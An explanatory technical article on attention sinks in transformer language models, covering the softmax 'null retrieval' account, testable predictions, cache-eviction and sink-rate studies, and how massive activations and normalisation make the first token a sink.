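# Attention sinks and dormant heads: is a head that attends to the first token retrieving nothing?

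## Why softmax attention needs somewhere to look when nothing matches

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of a transformer's attention regardless of its relevance to the text. Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models, and attention is the operation, computed by units called heads, that carries information between positions in the input. In many of these models the sink is the first token, often a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker that is identical for every text and so carries no information about any particular one. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the name in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* while studying why models fail on very long texts once the opening tokens drop out of memory. They attribute sinks to the fact that attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even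 when no earlier token is a strong match.

On this explanation, a sink results from a failed lookup. When nothing matches, the head falls back on a default that returns almost nothing. We can call this null retrieval. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, discusses it as "no-op theory", after the processor instruction that does nothing. An attention head performs a no-op when its output is so small that the token's representation barely changes. Whether trained models work this way is an empirical question, but the attention formula gives a reason to expect it.

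### Queries, keys and values

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. From the residual vector $x_i$ at position $i$, a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. Queries and keys exist to be compared with one another, and the value is the content that a position delivers when another position attends to it. With head dimension $d$, the computation is

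$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(z_{im})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The scores $z_{ij}$ are the logits, the softmax turns them into the weights $a_{ij}$, and $y_i$ is the head's output, which a further matrix maps back to the width of the residual stream. The sums stop at $i$ because a model that predicts text from left to right uses a causal mask, which limits each position to itself and earlier ones. The first token is therefore the only key visible to every query, and Xiao and colleagues think this is why sinks tend to form there.

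Softmax weights are always positive and sum to one, so a head cannot abstain, as Wang (2026) puts it in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*. Wang credits this observation to Evan Miller, who proposed changing the softmax denominator in 2023 to fix the problem. Su and colleagues note that a token's weight can reach exactly zero only if its logit is infinitely lower than another token's.

Softmax also weights keys only by their scores relative to each other, with no absolute threshold for what counts as a match. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the weights do not change. A head in which every key scores −50 therefore produces the same output as one in which every key scores +50.

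### Attention as averaging and as recall

Kernel smoothing, an older idea from statistics, helps show what a head returns when a lookup fails. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) rewrote attention as a kernel smoother, which estimates a quantity at one point by averaging known values, weighted by how similar their locations are to that point. One could estimate the temperature in a village this way from the readings of surrounding weather stations. In attention, the query is the village's location, the keys are the stations' locations, the values are their readings, and the causal mask determines which stations are available.

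*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves et al., 2026) shows that when queries and keys have unit length, softmax attention is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a standard regression method, with a Gaussian kernel. This holds because $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert k_j - q\rVert^2 = 1 - k_j \cdot q$ for unit vectors, so a larger dot product means a shorter distance. A Gaussian never reaches zero, so every key contributes at least a little, and in a long text many small contributions from irrelevant positions can dilute the relevant one.

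Other kernels reach zero beyond a certain distance. If every key lies outside that range, normalising the weights means dividing zero by zero, and the estimator is undefined. Santos and colleagues treat this as a defect and repair it by widening the kernel until the weights sum to one, or by anchoring it to the best-matching key. Both repairs avoid the division by zero by guaranteeing that at least one key receives positive weight, so the head still has no way to return nothing.

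The other idea is associative memory. A Hopfield network stores patterns and, given a partial or noisy cue, recalls the pattern most like it. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, constructed a modern version with continuous values whose update rule is

$$\xi^{\text{new}} = X\, \text{softmax}(\beta X^{\top} \xi),$$

where the columns of $X$ are the stored patterns, $\xi$ is the cue and $\beta$ sets how sharply the network prefers the best match. Putting keys in place of the patterns and a query in place of the cue, setting $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d}$ and multiplying by a value matrix turns this into transformer attention. A head, on this view, performs one step of recall.

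How good the recall is depends on separation. Ramsauer and colleagues define the separation of a pattern as its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern, and they prove that the retrieval error shrinks exponentially as this gap grows. Well-separated patterns come back almost intact after one update. Where several patterns resemble each other and stand apart from the rest, the network settles near the average of that group. And where no pattern stands out, the softmax is close to uniform and the network ends up near the mean of everything it has stored. (*Test-time regression (2025)* brings the two pictures together by deriving softmax attention as an associative memory that works through nonparametric regression.)

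Both accounts give the same result for a failed lookup, which follows from the attention formula. If all $n$ visible keys have equal logits, each weight is $1/n$ and the output is the plain average of the values, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j v_j$.

That average may be small, because values that point in unrelated directions mostly cancel. The mean of 100 such vectors of equal length is about a tenth as long as any one of them. But any component the values share survives the averaging in full. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) offers some direct evidence that the average can be harmful. At the layers tested, taking the weight a head had placed on its sink and spreading it evenly over the last 64 keys hurt the model more than setting the head's whole output to zero. Some of the damage may have occurred because later layers had not received such averages in training. A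 flat attention pattern can also be useful, since it can summarize the whole context. Ramsauer and colleagues found that heads in the first layers of trained models mostly average over everything.

### What a sink with an empty value does

Engineers who build lookups by hand tend to include an entry for "not found". *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026), which specifies the weights of its transformers directly instead of training them, gives each attention layer a null key and a null value to supply the output when no other key matches. In *Rectified Lagrangian for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Modern Hopfield Networks*, Moriai, Inoue and colleagues (2025) address the lack of such an option in associative memories for images, where the network assigned every picture to a stored pattern, however unfamiliar the picture. Their modified network sums the exponentials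 of all the match scores and returns the zero vector if the total is below a threshold $\gamma$. Above the threshold, recall proceeds as usual.

A sink can give an ordinary attention head a softer version of this rule. Suppose that one key, the sink, has logit $z_s$ and a value of exactly zero. Write $C = \sum_j \exp(z_j)$ for the sum over all the other tokens. The weight on any of those tokens is then

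$$a_j = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{C + \exp(z_s)} = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{C} \cdot \frac{C}{C + \exp(z_s)} .$$

The fraction $\exp(z_j)/C$ is the weight token $j$ would have if the sink were absent. The factor beside it is the same for every token and equals one minus the sink's own weight $a_s$. Multiplying by the values and summing gives

$$y = (1 - a_s)\; y_{\text{without sink}},$$

since the sink itself contributes $a_s \cdot 0$. The sink shortens the head's output and leaves its direction alone.

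Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, derive this identity for standard language models, where it holds approximately because the first token's value vector is close to zero. They also rewrite the factor as $1 - a_s = \sigma(\log C - z_s)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The sink's logit $z_s$ thus provides an absolute standard that softmax otherwise lacks, and the head's output shrinks as $\log C$, a measure of the total match in the context, falls below it. Moriai and colleagues' rule compares the same quantity with $\log \gamma$, but their network switches abruptly instead of gradually.

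For example, if a head gives each irrelevant key a logit of 0, the sink a logit of 8, and the true match, when the text contains one, a logit of 12, the exponentials are 1, about 2,981 and about 162,755.

| Irrelevant keys | True match present? | Weight on sink | Weight on match | Weight on all irrelevant keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no | 97% | – | 3% |
| 100 | yes | 2% | 98% | under 0.1% |
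| 10,000 | no | 23% | – | 77% |
| 10,000 | yes | 2% | 93% | 6% |

With 100 irrelevant keys, the head works well as a lookup. When no key matches, it outputs only 3% of the average of the irrelevant values, and when one matches, it outputs almost all of that key's value. With 10,000 irrelevant keys, a match still easily outweighs the rest, but when no key matches, the head adds 77% of the irrelevant average to the residual stream.

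The individual keys are no different between the two cases, but the total $C$ grows with their number. A sink's logit therefore has to exceed $\log n$ to absorb most of the weight, and $\log 10{,}000$ is 9.2. Raising the sink's logit to 12.6 would bring its share back to 97%, but would also cut the match's share to 35% unless the match's logit rises by the same 4.6. Real logits also vary from key to key. If the irrelevant ones follow a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, their exponentials average about 7.4 instead of 1, and the sink's share with 100 keys drops from 97% to about 80%. The share a fixed sink absorbs thus depends on the context length, and a model that relies on one needs either large logits or queries that adapt to the context.

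### Five predictions of null retrieval

The algebra shows that a head could use a sink to retrieve nothing. It does not show that trained heads do this, since a head could in principle put its weight on the first token for many other reasons. Null retrieval has consequences that experiments can check.

1. **The same head uses the sink when its trigger is absent and attends to content when the trigger is present.** The trigger is whatever the head's queries and keys match on. A dormant head, one that on a given input attends mainly to the sink and adds little, should therefore become active on other inputs. A head that rests on every input may simply be unused. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers (2026)* proves that a toy task of this conditional kind forces a single softmax layer to form a sink.

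2. **The sink adds little to the head's output.** A head can produce a small output by letting several values cancel, but hardly so once one token has nearly all the weight. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, turn this into a bound. If the sink's weight is at least $1-\epsilon$, the output is no longer than $\delta$ and no value is longer than $V_{\max}$, then the sink's value can be no longer than $(\delta + \epsilon V_{\max})/(1-\epsilon)$. For a sink with 97% of the weight and an output at most 5% as long as the largest value, that comes to about 8% of $V_{\max}$. Researchers call an unusually small sink value value drain, and its absence in a strong sink would rule out a no-op.

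3. **The identity of the sink token hardly matters.** An empty answer needs a key that every query can reach and a value close to zero, and many tokens could supply both. This is the point of an experiment in which Xiao and colleagues put line breaks in place of a text's opening tokens.

4. **The sink moves if the head gains another empty option.** One such option is what Wang calls a phantom key, an extra entry in the softmax that belongs to no token and has a value fixed at zero. If the first token serves only as a place to put unwanted weight, a model trained with a phantom key should have less use for it.

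5. **The sink disappears if attention weights need not sum to one.** A head that can give every token a weight near zero has no surplus to dispose of. One might ask why designers keep the constraint at all, and part of the answer is practical: *Test-time regression* notes that softmax attention without normalisation is unstable to train.

Predictions 4 and 5 overlap more than their wording suggests. Miller's proposal adds 1 to the softmax denominator, so the weights on real tokens no longer sum to one. Xiao and colleagues point out that this is mathematically the same as adding a token whose key and value are both zero. An experiment with that design therefore tests both predictions at once. Testing them separately requires a different design, such as an extra learned token under ordinary softmax or attention with no normalisation.

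### The rival readings

Other accounts start from the same attention maps.

- Sinks may limit over-mixing, the repeated averaging across tokens that makes their representations too similar, and so be useful even to a head that has found a match.
- Sinks may rescale updates, with intermediate sink weights setting how strongly a head's findings count instead of marking that it found none.
- Sinks may carry information, as in what Fesser and colleagues call broadcast, where the sink has a value of ordinary size and delivers the same content to many positions.
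- Sinks may act as a bias, which Su and colleagues describe as a fixed contribution to attention that does not depend on the input.
- Sinks may provide a reference frame, a stable point that helps to organise the geometry of the other tokens' representations.

The five predictions distinguish some of these accounts from null retrieval better than others. Broadcast conflicts with prediction 2, because its sink must have a substantial value. Over-mixing and rescaling are much harder to distinguish from null retrieval, because both can work through a sink with an empty value and neither would need the sink once the model had another way to reduce a head's output. Prediction 1 is the informative test for these two, in particular whether a head's sink weight depends on whether there is a match or on something else, such as the length of the context.

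## What attention maps and cache tests show

In 2019, two groups mapped where the heads of trained language models direct their attention. Both found that much of it went to tokens with no content of their own, a pattern that was named the attention sink years later. They suggested that the heads attended to these tokens because no other token was more useful.

### Separators in BERT, first tokens in GPT-2

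BERT, a Google model from 2018, reads a whole passage at once, without a causal mask, and is trained to fill in hidden words. Its input has a classification token at the start and a separator token after each segment. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran the base version, which has 144 heads in 12 layers, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators. If heads spread their attention evenly, a token that occurs twice in a 128-token passage would receive about 1/64 of it. Early layers favoured the classification token, and the deepest layers favoured periods and commas.

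More than 90% of the separators' attention went to separators. This counts against the explanation that the separator gathers a summary of its segment for other tokens to read, because heads should then attend broadly across the segment when they process the separator. In one head of layer 8, the object of a verb attends to the correct verb 87% of the time, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. Prediction 1 describes this behaviour, although Clark and colleagues illustrate the attention to the separator with example sentences and give no count. They suggested that heads attend to the separator as a no-op when their own function does not apply.

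They then tested whether this attention matters, by computing how strongly the model's loss $L$ responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separator becomes high, the gradients for it become very small. Since $y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, the gradient for a single weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i} \cdot v_j ,$$

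which is small if the separator's value vector is short or points in a direction that hardly affects the loss. Either would suit a no-op. But the derivative describes a small change to one weight while all others stay fixed, and softmax does not allow that. Any weight a head takes away from the separator has to go to other tokens, and the gradient test leaves out what happens then.

GPT-2 has a causal mask and no separators inside a sentence. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that its smallest version directs 57% of its attention to the first token of a sentence, and that some heads direct more than 97% there. Part of this follows from the mask, because early positions can attend to only a few tokens. If attention were spread evenly, the first token of a 28-token sentence (about the average length in their data) would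 still receive 14%. Vig and Belinkov explained the rest by proposing that tokens attend to the first one by default when there is nothing relevant to attend to. They named this "null attention" and excluded it from their analysis as uninformative. A larger version of GPT-2 behaves similarly. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the first token receives 52% of its attention and is the most attended key for 76% of query-head pairs.

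### Evicting the first tokens from memory

Xiao and colleagues experimented on the cache that models use while generating text and found that a model cannot do without the first token, which suggests that the token contributes something.

The causal mask prevents later tokens from changing the keys and values of earlier ones, so the software computes these once and stores them in the key-value cache. The cache grows with the text unless a sliding window limits it to the most recent entries, say 1,024. Once the window is full, each new entry replaces the oldest. The first token's entry is discarded first, and the model's predictions collapse as soon as that happens.

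The softmax denominator explains why. Removing a sink with weight $a_s$ multiplies the weights on all remaining tokens by $1/(1-a_s)$, which undoes the shrinking the sink caused. If the sink holds half the weight, the factor is 2. In the earlier example of a head with 100 irrelevant keys and about 97% of its weight on the sink, the factor is about 31. That head was adding almost nothing, and now it adds the full average of 100 irrelevant values. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, nearly all heads beyond the first two layers attend heavily to the opening of the text, so this happens throughout the network at once.

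The collapse is also consistent with the tiny gradients in BERT, because a head can depend on a sink's share of the softmax denominator even when the sink's content is useless to it.

Xiao and colleagues measured the damage as perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely next tokens. They ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens with room for 1,024 cache entries. With only recent tokens in the cache, perplexity was 5,158 (the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens). Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with four line breaks gave 5.60. Perplexity therefore depended on having tokens at the start of the cache, but depended little on what those tokens were, as prediction 3 requires.

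A slower comparison method supports the same conclusion. It also drops the beginning of the text, but it recomputes all keys and values in the window for every new token. Perplexity stays about as low as with the four retained tokens. The oldest token in the window is now the first one the model processes, so it can presumably take over as the sink.

Models vary considerably in how much they depend on their opening tokens. The table shows perplexities on 400,000 tokens of books, with a total of 4,096 cache entries for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others. Figures are comparable only within a row because the models divide text into tokens differently.

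| Model | Recent tokens only | 1 initial token kept | 2 kept | 4 kept | 8 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |

Falcon's perplexity rises by only about 50% without its first token, while Llama's rises several hundredfold. Llama-2-7B is also the only one of the four models that needs about four initial tokens. Xiao and colleagues attribute the use of several sinks to how developers prepare training data. Llama 2's developers put a start marker in front of each paragraph before cutting the text into chunks of equal length, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token and the model had no consistent first token. Small models that the same researchers trained with a dedicated sink token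 needed only that token. This explanation may be right for Llama, but it does not explain why the other three models need only one token, unless their training data began more uniformly. Llama-2-7B may also have a second sink later in the text, at the first period or line break, and extra initial tokens may partly make up for its loss. The cache experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

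### How common sinks are

Attention maps are hard to compare across models with a thousand heads each. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced a single number for this purpose, the sink rate. For a text of $T$ tokens, they average the weight a head gives to the first token over all positions and count the head if the average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

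$$\alpha = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i1}, \qquad \text{sink rate} = \text{share of heads with } \alpha > \epsilon .$$

They set $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$. Uniform attention would give $\alpha = 0.07$ at that length, so a head needs about four times that to pass the threshold.

By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B have a sink on ordinary text. The figure is 97% for Mistral-7B, 92% for Llama-2-7B and 77% for GPT-2 XL. Fine-tuning a model for conversation changes the rate little, except in Mistral-7B, where it falls to 88%. Even Pythia-14M, with 14 million parameters, has sinks.

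Gu and colleagues also fed the models tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The sink rate was then 91% for Llama-3-8B, 90% for Llama-2-7B, 75% for Mistral-7B and 70% for GPT-2 XL. Sinks therefore do not depend on meaningful text. It is less clear whether the result favours null retrieval. Most heads should find less to match in random tokens, so the simplest version of the theory predicts that they would attend more to the sink, yet the rate fell in all four models. The measure may be partly responsible, since the rate does not change when the sink weight of a head already counted as a sink head rises from 60% to 90%. Random text is also unlike anything in training and may produce accidental matches.

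A higher threshold lowers the sink rate, and so does a longer text, especially when the threshold is high. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the best threshold; they chose 0.3 because it is fairly strict and not too sensitive to length. The decline with length fits the earlier arithmetic for a sink with a fixed logit. A rate of 99% measured on 64 tokens therefore can't be assumed to hold for a context of 100,000.

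Other definitions depend on text length differently. Su and colleagues describe a rule that counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives across a text exceeds the average token's total by a large factor, such as 1,000. Each position distributes exactly one unit of attention, so the average total is 1. No token can therefore qualify in a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens, and in a text of 4,096 tokens, a token needs an average weight of about 24%.

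Heads may do more than rest even when the sink rate is near 100%. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, from November 2026, examines all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 2,048-token passages from novels. Sinks received 60% of all attention, with 84% in layer 2 and under 40% in layers 0 and 13. Sinks were defined broadly, as the first 64 positions, all line breaks and any key with more than 5% of the attention in a passage. Even so, the median head put at least 90% of its weight on sinks for only 3.8% of its queries, and a quarter of the heads did so for more than 22.6%. Most attention to sinks in this model is therefore partial. If a head either found its match or rested, its weights on sinks would mostly be near 0 or 1. The many intermediate weights fit the view that sinks rescale a head's output at least as well.

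### Newer models

Most of the figures above describe models from 2019 to 2024. Sinks persist in later models but look less uniform. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) located the first layer in which at least half of the heads give the first token more than 30% of their attention. They excluded the first 16 positions, where there are few other tokens to attend to.

In Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, 499 of 500 texts of 256 tokens reached this point at layer 7. The median stayed at layer 7 for lengths of 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens and for all 24 tested combinations of thresholds and starting positions. In the Chinese model GLM-Z1-32B, the median layer ranged from 6 to 11 depending on the settings, and the sinks faded and returned several times within a single pass through the network. Sinks also came and went in Qwen3.6-27B. In Google's Gemma 3-12B, they appeared early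 and grew stronger later.

A single average over layers is particularly misleading for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Some of its layers see the whole text, while others see only a window of recent tokens, which soon excludes the first token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) shows the model's sinks rising and falling from layer to layer, probably for this reason. The sinks appear even though each head also has a sink logit, a learned number in the softmax denominator that can absorb attention without any token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) likewise reports that many heads attended to the first token, and that some still did after this kind of sink logit was added.

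Not all heads attend mainly to the first token. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) shows maps from Gemma-3-4B in which one head attends strongly to the first token, another attends to each token's own position, and a third spreads its attention evenly.

The share of attention that goes to the first token also varies by chance between training runs. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) trained the same very small model three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and the first token received 46%, 9% and 41% of the attention. The average of 32% is not far from the 47% the paper quotes for a model with 15 billion parameters, but a large difference between two small models trained once each could come from the seed alone.

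### Which tokens become sinks

Sinks also form away from the start of a text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) catalogued them using the massive activations associated with them. These are extremely large values in a few dimensions of a token's hidden state. In the models examined, attention concentrates on the tokens that have these values. The table combines the paper's catalogue with later findings.

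| Models | Tokens that act as sinks |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, MPT, Llama-2-13B | The first token |
| Llama-3.1-8B | The BOS token (on prose) |
| Llama-2-7B, OLMo | The first token and the first delimiter, such as a period |
| Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 | The first token, delimiters including commas, and words such as "and", "from" and "of" |
| Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, QwQ | The first token and, from the middle layers on, uninformative tokens anywhere in the text |
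| NLLB-200 (translation) | Language tags and punctuation |

The entries for OLMo and Llama-3.1-8B come from *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), which suggests that code in the training data explains the difference. Delimiters carry meaning in code, and Llama 3.1 was trained on about 2.6 trillion tokens of code, compared with at most 0.16 trillion for Llama 2, so its delimiters would have been less likely to become attention sinks. The idea is plausible, but it rests on three models and does not explain why Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, which were trained on the same corpus, differ in the same way.

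In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen models on long mathematical solutions and found tokens that behave normally until the middle of the network, then become weaker sinks for 2 to 22 layers. They found no such secondary sinks in several of the 11 model families they tested, including Llama 3.1 and Phi-4. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that in NLLB-200, Meta's translation model, whether a token becomes a sink depends on its type rather than its position.

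The variety in this list supports the broad form of prediction 3, since many different tokens can serve as sinks. But nearly all of them are common and carry little meaning, so the choice is not arbitrary. Sun, Chen and colleagues propose that a model loses least by repurposing such tokens.

Even that preference disappears at the start of a text. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed every vocabulary item in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed massive activations there. The exceptions were mostly characters that were rare in the training data.

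Training can still tie the role to one token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports from controlled training runs that if a model has always seen the BOS token first, removing it at inference removes the sink. Models trained without a BOS token use whatever comes first. In Mistral-7B, the role also seems to be tied to the BOS token. *House of Cards* (2024) shows that the model's massive activations sit on the BOS token when the text opens with it and on the first period otherwise. A sink measurement on Mistral therefore depends on whether the researcher included the BOS token. These results are compatible with null retrieval, which requires an empty entry but does not require that any token be able to fill that role.

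### Weight is not contribution

The line-break test rules out only that heads need the particular words at the beginning of a text. The vocabulary experiment shows why the test can't establish that the sink delivers nothing. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that tokens with massive activations have almost identical hidden states after normalisation, whichever tokens they are. Replacing the first token with a line break therefore changes the input but may leave what the sink delivers nearly unchanged. A sink with an empty value would pass the test, but so would one that adds the same substantial vector to every text, as the bias reading proposes.

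Evicting the first token from the cache also can't show whether a head retrieves anything from it. Eviction raises the other tokens' attention weights whatever the sink's value vector is. If performance then collapses, the test shows that the model depends on the sink's term in the softmax denominator, but not whether it also needed something from the value.

An attention map shows only the weights $a_{ij}$, but a token's contribution to a head's output is $a_{ij} v_j$. When a text has more tokens than the head has dimensions, different sets of weights can produce the same output, because some combinations of value vectors cancel. In an ordinary attention map, separators, punctuation and the classification token all look like sinks. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) removed the part of BERT's attention that cannot affect the output because of this cancellation.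 In the final layer, separators and punctuation then became much less prominent, while the classification token stayed prominent.

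## How the sink works inside the model

The first token's key and value both come from its hidden state, so how much information a head can retrieve from the sink depends on how the network builds that state. In most current models, the causal mask gives the first token an unusual attention output, and an early feed-forward block amplifies this into a massive activation. Normalisation then reduces the result to almost the same vector for every text.

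### How the first token stands out

The causal mask leaves the first token nothing to attend to except itself. Its weight on itself is 1 in every head, so each head outputs the token's own value, $y_1 = v_1$. Later tokens get a weighted average of several values. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, model the difference by treating each value as a unit vector $v_j = \alpha u + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\, s_j$, where the direction $u$ is common to all tokens and the $s_j$ are random directions perpendicular to it. The expected squared length of a head's output is then

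$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y_i \rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2) \sum_j a_{ij}^2 .$$

The sum equals 1 for the first token. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens, it equals $1/n$ because the individual parts mostly cancel. The first attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B behaves roughly this way. The length of its output falls from 0.87 at position 0 to 0.66 at position 8 and 0.59 at position 64.

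A vector's length alone does not make its token a sink, however. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) altered the attention outputs $o$ of a token in the middle of a text in Llama-2-7B. Replacing $o$ with $\mu + \lambda(o - \mu)$, which moves the outputs away from their mean $\mu$, turned the token into a sink, whereas multiplying $o$ by a constant did not. Averaging brings most tokens' outputs closer to that mean, but not the first token's.

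A token at another position should therefore also become a sink if it can attend only to itself. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) restricted the 16th token in this way in ordinary texts without a BOS token. The table shows the share of heads with a sink at each position.

| Model | First token | 16th token, normal | 16th token, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
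| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 0.7% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92% | 0.1% | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B | 82% | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 73% | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3% | 4% | 15% |

These models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key through an angle that depends on that position. Giving the first key the angle of a randomly chosen later position never lowered the sink rate by more than three percentage points, so the first key's rotation contributes little to the sink.

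Periods and line breaks can reach the same state without any intervention. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the embeddings of these tokens are unusually large after normalisation in the early layers, so in many heads the tokens attend mainly to themselves.

Mistral is the exception in the table because its sink depends on the BOS token. When Peng and colleagues removed that token, Mistral's sink rate fell from 87% to 2%. Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 94% to 89%, and from the third layer on, removing the token made almost no difference. Llama can therefore rebuild the sink from position alone within two layers. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to sliding-window attention, which would have hidden the first token from most positions during Mistral's training. That explanation needs more support. Gu and colleagues trained small models with a sliding window,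 and these still formed sinks on the first token of texts without a BOS token, as long as the window was large enough.

### From a faint signal to a massive activation

After attention, each layer passes every token separately through a feed-forward block. In Llama and Qwen models the block computes

$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}} h) \odot W_{\text{up}} h\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that for tokens about to develop massive activations, SiLU has hardly any effect. Each entry of the output is then a sum of products of two linear functions of $h$. In the few dimensions that develop massive activations, a single direction $s$ accounts for nearly all of that sum:

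$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\, (s \cdot h)^2 .$$

An input that aligns twice as well with $s$ produces four times the output. The affected dimensions share nearly the same $s$, so they always spike together and in fixed proportions.

In Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues trace the amplification to individual neurons in the feed-forward block of the second layer, such as neuron 7890. The first token activates this neuron strongly, while later tokens hardly activate it. The neuron's output weights are close to zero except in a few dimensions of the residual stream, including dimension 2533, where the massive activation appears.

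This happens in the second of 32 layers in Llama-2-7B and the seventh of 36 in Qwen3-8B, about where Yang and Song found that sinks begin in that model. Later layers typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to these dimensions, so the activation persists until a layer near the end of the network adds a value of similar size and opposite sign.

This account does not fully explain why nearly every vocabulary item ends up aligned with $s$ when it comes first. Peng and colleagues' formula explains why the first token differs from later ones, but averaging leaves the shared part $\alpha u$ intact and removes only what is individual to each token. The first token attends only to itself, so its output should vary more with the token's identity than later tokens' outputs do. Sun, Canziani and colleagues point out that attention applies the same fixed matrix to every first token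 and so can steer them all in one direction. This describes what the trained weights do, but not how one matrix does it for such different embeddings.

### How normalisation erases the token's content

Before each attention or feed-forward block, the model rescales the hidden state to a standard length:

$$\tilde{h} = \sqrt{D}\; \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

where $D$ is the width of the residual stream. Learned gains then stretch or shrink each dimension. Suppose that $D$ is 4,096 and every entry of $h$ has size 1. Normalisation leaves such a vector alone. If one entry is 1,000 instead, that entry becomes about 64 and all the others shrink to about 0.06. The token's original content is still in the residual stream, but the next block receives very little of it.

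Li and colleagues measured the result in the third layer of Llama-2-7B. After normalisation and gains, dimension 2533 of the first token has a value of 1.26, while the average size across dimensions is 0.005. The affected dimensions also keep fixed proportions, so different first tokens end up with nearly identical states, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed.

The large activation also keeps this vector stable. Peng and colleagues derive that a small change $\delta$ to a hidden state alters the normalised state by about $\delta_\perp / r$, where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of the change perpendicular to the hidden state and $r$ is the hidden state's length divided by $\sqrt{D}$. They use this formula to explain why the direction survives training updates, but it also applies to what later layers add to the token.

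### A short key that points the right way

If one dimension $c$ holds nearly all of the normalised vector, the sink's key in any head is approximately

$$k_s \approx g\, W_K e_c ,$$

a constant $g$ times one column of the head's key matrix. The text has no influence on it. With several affected dimensions the key is a fixed combination of a few columns, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues find that sink keys typically occupy only one or two of a head's dimensions, of which there are 128 in Llama-2-7B.

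A key can attract attention by being long or by pointing in the same direction as the queries, since $q_i \cdot k_s = \lVert q_i \rVert\, \lVert k_s \rVert \cos(q_i, k_s)$. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B, the first token's key is much shorter than the average key, but its cosine with the queries is so much larger that the first token still gets the highest score.

Whether a head has a sink therefore depends on its queries. Sun, Canziani and colleagues find that queries lie closer to the sink's key than to the keys of ordinary tokens in heads with a sink, and about equally far from both in heads without one. Li and colleagues report that in some heads of Llama-2-7B's third layer, the main direction of the query matrix lines up with the sink's key, so nearly every token has a positive score with the sink.

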